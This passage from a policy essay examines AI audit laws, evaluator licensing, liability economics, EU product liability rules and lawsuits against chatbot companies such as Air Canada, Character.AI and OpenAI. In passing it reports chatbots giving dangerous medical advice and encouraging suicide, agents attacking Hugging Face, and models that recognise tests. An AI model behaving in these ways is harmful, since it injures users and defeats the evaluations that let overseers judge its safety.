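Supporters see the two laws as groundwork. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) argues that the state has too little money and expertise to audit AI systems itself, and that mandatory audits would stop companies from cutting safety to keep up with competitors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with "more required or expected audits". In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, said California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

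Business groups argued that AI auditing was too immature. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said the field lacked common standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources, and preferred that companies assess the impact of their own systems. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations called the field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They have a point about the shortage of auditors, but it is a better argument for building a profession than for opposing a bill that would register auditors and set standards for them. The state agency responsible estimated that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the 2025 version of the bill, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

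If audits are voluntary, the companies that choose them may be those with the least to hide or, as with the website seals, those that most need to reassure people. California had repeatedly removed audit requirements from AI bills before Adam's Law made child-safety audits compulsory for companion chatbots. Newsom's November recommendations would extend compulsory testing to frontier models, but only if the legislature agrees.

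The Illinois legislature went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, the Attorney General can read the full report, and the developer has to publish a summary. These audits mainly check whether a developer is complying with the law, including by following its own safety framework. They could have settled whether OpenAI carried out the risk assessments it promised, but a developer could still pass by making modest promises and keeping them.

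### Should evaluators need a federal licence?

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would make large frontier developers hire a federally licensed, independent verification organisation to assess them twice a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue the licences and could suspend or revoke them. It would also set rules on conflicts of interest, read the results of the assessments and refer possible violations to the Attorney General.

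In the same month, Anthropic also proposed making independent evaluation compulsory, but it asked the government only to explore a licensing system. OpenAI has said it prefers federal requirements for independent assessments to state ones. Two of the biggest developers therefore accept compulsory evaluation in principle, and much of the argument is about who would be allowed to do it.

The argument for licensing evaluators is that without it, a company could satisfy the law by hiring an unqualified friend. A bad evaluator is worse than none if the public believes its report. Licensing also gives the government power over evaluators, because one that covers up a problem can lose its licence and with it its livelihood. Business groups in California similarly said that AI auditors needed certification and should face consequences for misconduct.

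But very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, and some of them are small nonprofits or university groups that might struggle with the paperwork for a licence. Licensing rules also have to define good practice, and methods that looked sound in 2025 may not work on models that recognise tests. The licensing office could favour large consulting firms because they are good at completing applications, or a hostile government could refuse a licence to an evaluator that had embarrassed it. One compromise would be to require licences only for compulsory assessments, so that anyone could still test public models and publish the results, as Gender Shades did.

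A licensed auditor can still do a poor inspection, however. TÜV Rheinland had official approval when it certified PIP, and every auditor in Gujarat had a certificate from the state. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested regulating frontier models the way the FAA regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing and a power to block unsafe releases. Most AI audits have no consequences, and that power would add one. But it didn't help with the 737 MAX, because the FAA didn't know enough about the software to use it.

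The House draft would give evaluators access to uncensored records and to the developer's staff, which would help with that problem. But the developer would still hire its own evaluator, unless the rules on conflicts of interest changed that. Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent, which is closer to what worked in Gujarat. Gujarat's random assignment would be harder to copy while only a few organisations are qualified, but a government testing body could start repeating a sample of their tests straight away.

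## Does liability make companies look for and fix bad behaviour?

Someone who gets hurt because of an AI system can sue the company behind it even if no auditor ever tested the system. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, an effect economists call deterrence. Deterrence doesn't require customers to read anything or legislators to decide in advance which precautions a company should take.

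### How the threat of a lawsuit changes precautions

In the standard economic model, a company keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than it would save in expected payments to victims. Those payments depend on how many people the product injures, how much harm each suffers, and how likely they are to trace the harm to the product and win compensation.

Suppose a chatbot would seriously injure 20 people a year if its developer took no precautions, and each injury would do $1 million of harm. The developer could add automatic screening of answers, then tests by doctors, then human review of risky conversations. The last three columns show the cost of the precautions plus the expected payments.

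| Precautions | Yearly cost | Injuries | Total if every victim wins | Total if half win | Total if one in five wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20 | $20m | $10m | $4m |
| Screening | $2m | 12 | $14m | $8m | $4.4m |
| Screening and doctors' tests | $5m | 7 | $12m | $8.5m | $6.4m |
| All three | $10m | 5 | $15m | $12.5m | $11m |

If every victim wins compensation, the developer's cheapest option is to use both screening and doctors' tests. This is also best for society, because adding human review would cost another $5 million and prevent only $2 million of harm. If half of the victims win, the developer saves money by dropping the doctors' tests, and five more people are injured each year. If one in five wins, doing nothing is cheapest, and injuries rise to 20 a year.

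One in five may be too high an estimate. A person who has a seizure after following a chatbot's advice may blame their epilepsy, and their family may never see the conversation. Researchers who examined the records of New York hospital patients from 1984 found that fewer than 2% of those injured by negligent care filed a claim.

If only one victim in five wins, courts could make up for the missing claims by awarding each winner $5 million, but American courts usually reserve such punitive damages for especially bad conduct. A disclosure law could also help by making harm easier to trace, for example by requiring developers to keep conversation records and give them to injured users. If this raised the chance of compensation from one in five to two in three, the developer in the example would add screening and doctors' tests, which would prevent 13 injuries a year even if no customers switched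 chatbots.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability it pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was.

Negligence can work better than strict liability when some victims never sue. Suppose a court would consider screening and doctors' tests reasonable care for a medical chatbot. A developer that does both spends $5 million and owes nothing for the seven remaining injuries. If half of the victims could win against a careless developer, screening alone would cost it $8 million including damages, so it would add the tests. Under strict liability, it would skip them. But if only one victim in five could win, the developer would still save money by doing nothing, even under negligence. Negligence also works only if courts know what reasonable care is, and there is no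 settled standard for a medical chatbot.

Strict liability gives companies a stronger reason than negligence law does to look for unknown dangers, because they have to pay for harm even from faults that no reasonable test would have found. Under negligence law, a careful company usually isn't liable for missing such faults, so it may gain little by inventing a better test.

Liability doesn't work well if the company can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $50 million runs a 1% risk each year of causing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only $500,000 a year. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 million a year to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer with more to lose might insist on the precaution.

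Another problem is that a case can take years. By then, the managers who skipped a test may have left and the company may have replaced the model several times. Some harm is also too diffuse for a lawsuit. A flattering chatbot might lead millions of people into slightly worse decisions, but few of them would lose enough to justify hiring a lawyer or be able to prove what they would have decided otherwise.

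### What happened when the law reduced payouts

US states unintentionally tested whether liability deters harm when they limited how much patients can win in malpractice suits. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals had more preventable adverse events after such limits. According to an abstract of the research on Public Citizen's blog, five states capped damages for non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering, between 2003 and 2005, and patient safety generally fell there compared with control states. Injuries rose but deaths did not, according to Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals.

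This is good evidence that liability had been preventing some injuries, provided that safety in the two groups of states would otherwise have followed similar trends. But Frakes and Jena used hospital and survey records from as early as 1979 and concluded, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, that liability plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. A modest effect would not be surprising if so few injured patients file claims and insurers, rather than doctors, usually pay the successful ones. On the legal site Jotwell, a review of Zabinski and Black's work calls the evidence on deterrence "maddeningly inconclusive" after four decades of research.

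Rubin and Shepherd associated the lawsuit limits that US states passed between 1981 and 2000 with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding road accidents. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people took more care when they could expect less compensation. The total combines several kinds of limits, one of which they associate with more deaths. States that limit lawsuits may also differ from other states in ways that affect accidents, so I would treat the figure cautiously.

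The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell are the best-known sceptics about product liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they calculate that getting one dollar to an accident victim through the courts costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. They argue that companies already have reasons to make products safe, because dangerous products lose customers and regulators set safety rules, and that insurance already compensates many victims. In an earlier summary, they wrote that research has not found that product liability improves safety "in a significant way".

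Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that this evidence came nowhere near justifying the conclusion, and that the law also matters because it lets injured people hold a company to account. They have a point, since liability could work even if nobody has proved that it does.

Polinsky and Shavell also accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak. AI fits that description fairly well, since users can rarely tell a dangerous chatbot from a safer one and most AI safety rules are new, narrow or postponed. Their argument against lawsuits is therefore much weaker for chatbots than for products like lawnmowers.

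Liability could also discourage useful inventions. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones, and that a bias against new kinds of risk could keep safer products off the market. A chatbot that sometimes gives bad medical advice might still do more good than harm for people who can't see a doctor, but a court hearing an injured user's case doesn't see the people the chatbot helped.

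### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985 and updated its rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

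A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Defects and causation are hard to prove when the evidence is on the company's computers, so the directive gives claimants some help.

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible | The court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence |
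| The company fails to disclose that evidence | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both |

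The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and courts must protect its trade secrets. Even so, a person who had a seizure after taking a chatbot's advice could ask for the developer's test results and earlier complaints, and a developer that refused would start the case at a disadvantage. But a missing "I am an AI" notice probably wouldn't help the claimant, because the rule requiring it isn't meant to prevent bad medical advice.

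The EU's new product liability directive may not cover bad advice. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled that printing dangerous advice about treating pain with grated horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive covers software but not information as such, so courts will have to decide whether to treat a chatbot's answer as software or as information.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that a company that still controls its software can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide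 a security update. This gives developers a reason to keep looking for faults after release.

According to Januschewsky, the Austrian government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing for negligence, including over harms that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination by a hiring tool. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that support the Commission's president are now divided over reviving it. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, and one of them wants the rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right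 member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

The AI Act mostly lets authorities punish companies and doesn't compensate victims, so it isn't a substitute for liability. The call for liability to cover testing also makes sense, because the attack on Hugging Face involved agents that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

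### What courts have decided so far

The clearest ruling against a company over a chatbot's answer concerned Air Canada. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly answered that customers could apply after their trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the correct policy was on a page of the airline's website that the chatbot had linked to.

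In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800, including interest and fees. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another, so an accurate disclosure elsewhere did not excuse a wrong answer. Such a small award wouldn't deter an airline by itself, but the same reasoning could apply to thousands of customers.

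Injury cases have gone less far. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the app. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech under the First Amendment.

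Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, adds that courts have refused to give chatbots the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. These rulings removed two of the companies' best defences, but they did not establish that a chatbot had caused anyone's death.

Garcia and several other families settled, and the courts closed their cases in October 2026. The terms of Garcia's settlement aren't public. As of 25 October, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app company.

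The lawsuits may still have changed the companies' behaviour. In 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after a family sued it over their 16-year-old son's death. Both changes are much bigger than any that AI-use notices have produced. But legislators, journalists and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were also pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

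Character.AI also illustrates the insolvency problem. Investors valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that its founders and dozens of employees left for Google in 2024, in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million, which it blamed on high development costs. It has also mentioned "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

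The winning bidders offered a little over $52 million in total for Character.ai's assets, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court will consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. Anyone with an unsettled claim would have to share the proceeds with the other creditors, and American bankruptcy law often lets a buyer take over a business without its old debts. Garcia had also sued Google and the two founders, which is one way for victims to reach a defendant that can pay.

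### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI has much more money and many more lawsuits. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good reason that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence and suicide. None of the state cases had produced a ruling by 25 October.

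Private plaintiffs have brought more than a dozen other cases in California, and the courts are handling many of them together. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of these plaintiffs, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI denies responsibility for what users do. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

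Causation will be hard to prove in many of these cases. A transcript can prove what a chatbot said, which is more evidence than most victims of bad advice have, but it can't prove what the person would have done if the chatbot hadn't said it.

Congress could make the standard clearer. Merken and Scarcella report that senators are considering bills that would require AI companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under one proposal, the Commerce Department could demand evidence of those steps, which would let officials judge a company's care before anyone got hurt. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, relies more on the courts. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue over defective designs and missing warnings.

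### When a disclosure becomes evidence

A published statement can make a company liable even if the system it describes never injures anyone. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, which could include hiding a known security weakness or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. In October 2026 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*; CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC hasn't announced any finding that either company broke the law.

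Mandatory disclosures give investigators more statements to compare. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026), which is three lawyers' advice to companies, describes how this worked against Cruise. Investors sued after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact, while regulators' records described the dragging. In 2025, a judge used that difference in deciding to let important parts of the lawsuit continue.

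Connecticut's new AI law could have a similar effect. It requires large frontier developers to give their directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymised reports of catastrophic risk. Directors who have received such a summary will find it harder to tell a court that the company's leaders didn't know about the reported risks.

Lawsuits can also uncover things that no law requires companies to disclose, because in the stage called discovery each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. After a woman died in a Chevrolet Cobalt in 2010, her parents sued General Motors. An engineer working for their lawyer found that GM had changed the design of the car's ignition switch without changing the part number. The older switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags.

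Federal safety officials had seen reports of Cobalt airbags failing but decided not to open a formal investigation. Through a lawsuit, one family uncovered the faulty ignition switch that the officials had missed, though years too late for most of the victims. GM began recalling the cars in 2014, eventually covering about 2.6 million, and its compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths.

AI developers' logs and test results could be just as revealing. But courts often let companies keep such documents confidential, and most cases settle. The families who settled with Character.AI received compensation, but the settlement also took away a chance for the public to see what the company had known.

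### Reasons to write vaguely and not to look

The threat of discovery also affects what people write down. A 2008 GM presentation advised employees to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". An engineer reading a report worded this way years later might not realise that it described a danger.

Courts can also reward vagueness in public statements. In the Cruise case, the judge let investors sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4 autonomy", a term with a technical definition, but not over the description "fully driverless". Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public and to watch for words such as "all" and "every", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. This advice is sensible for companies, but following it makes their disclosures less informative.

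A more serious danger is that companies will avoid looking for faults. Suppose a chatbot may already have injured ten people, each of whom could claim $1 million. Without internal evidence, each has a 20% chance of winning, so the developer expects to pay $2 million. A test that confirmed the fault would raise that chance to 80% and the expected payments to $8 million. Fixing the fault would save the developer $3 million in future claims, which is less than the $6 million the test would add to past ones. The developer is therefore financially better off not testing, even though more people would be hurt as a result.

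Under American law, a victim generally can't use a later repair as proof that the product was defective or the company negligent. The rule doesn't cover the test report that led to the repair.

The states suing OpenAI cite the company's own admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. The use of those admissions gives developers a new reason to worry about disclosing incidents, though it would be perverse if other developers responded by disclosing less.

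The fear that admitting mistakes leads to lawsuits may be exaggerated. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting mistakes to patients and offering compensation. New claims later fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Other changes in Michigan could explain some of the drop, but admitting mistakes didn't cause the surge in claims that hospital lawyers often fear.

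### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect AI developers from many lawsuits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products. In return, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model, its limitations and the instructions that govern its behaviour. This would give developers a reason to write detailed disclosures instead of vague ones.

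The main objection to such protection is that injured people pay for it. In the example of the ten victims, keeping the test report out of court would make the developer willing to test but cost the victims $6 million in expected compensation. If a safe harbour depends on paperwork, a developer could also describe a dangerous fault accurately, leave it in place and owe nothing. Protection that depends on passing an audit, as in an early version of California's SB 813, would be better only if the auditor were good.

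Aviation has a narrower kind of protection. American pilots can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional rule violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and passengers keep their right to sue the airline. The system has collected more than two million reports, many of them about mistakes that no inspector would have seen.

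AI law could copy that arrangement by reducing fines and punitive damages for developers that promptly report an incident, hand over their records and fix the fault. Victims could still claim the same compensation, and because those claims can be large, developers would still have some reason to avoid looking for faults. Requiring developers to run the tests would address that problem more directly.
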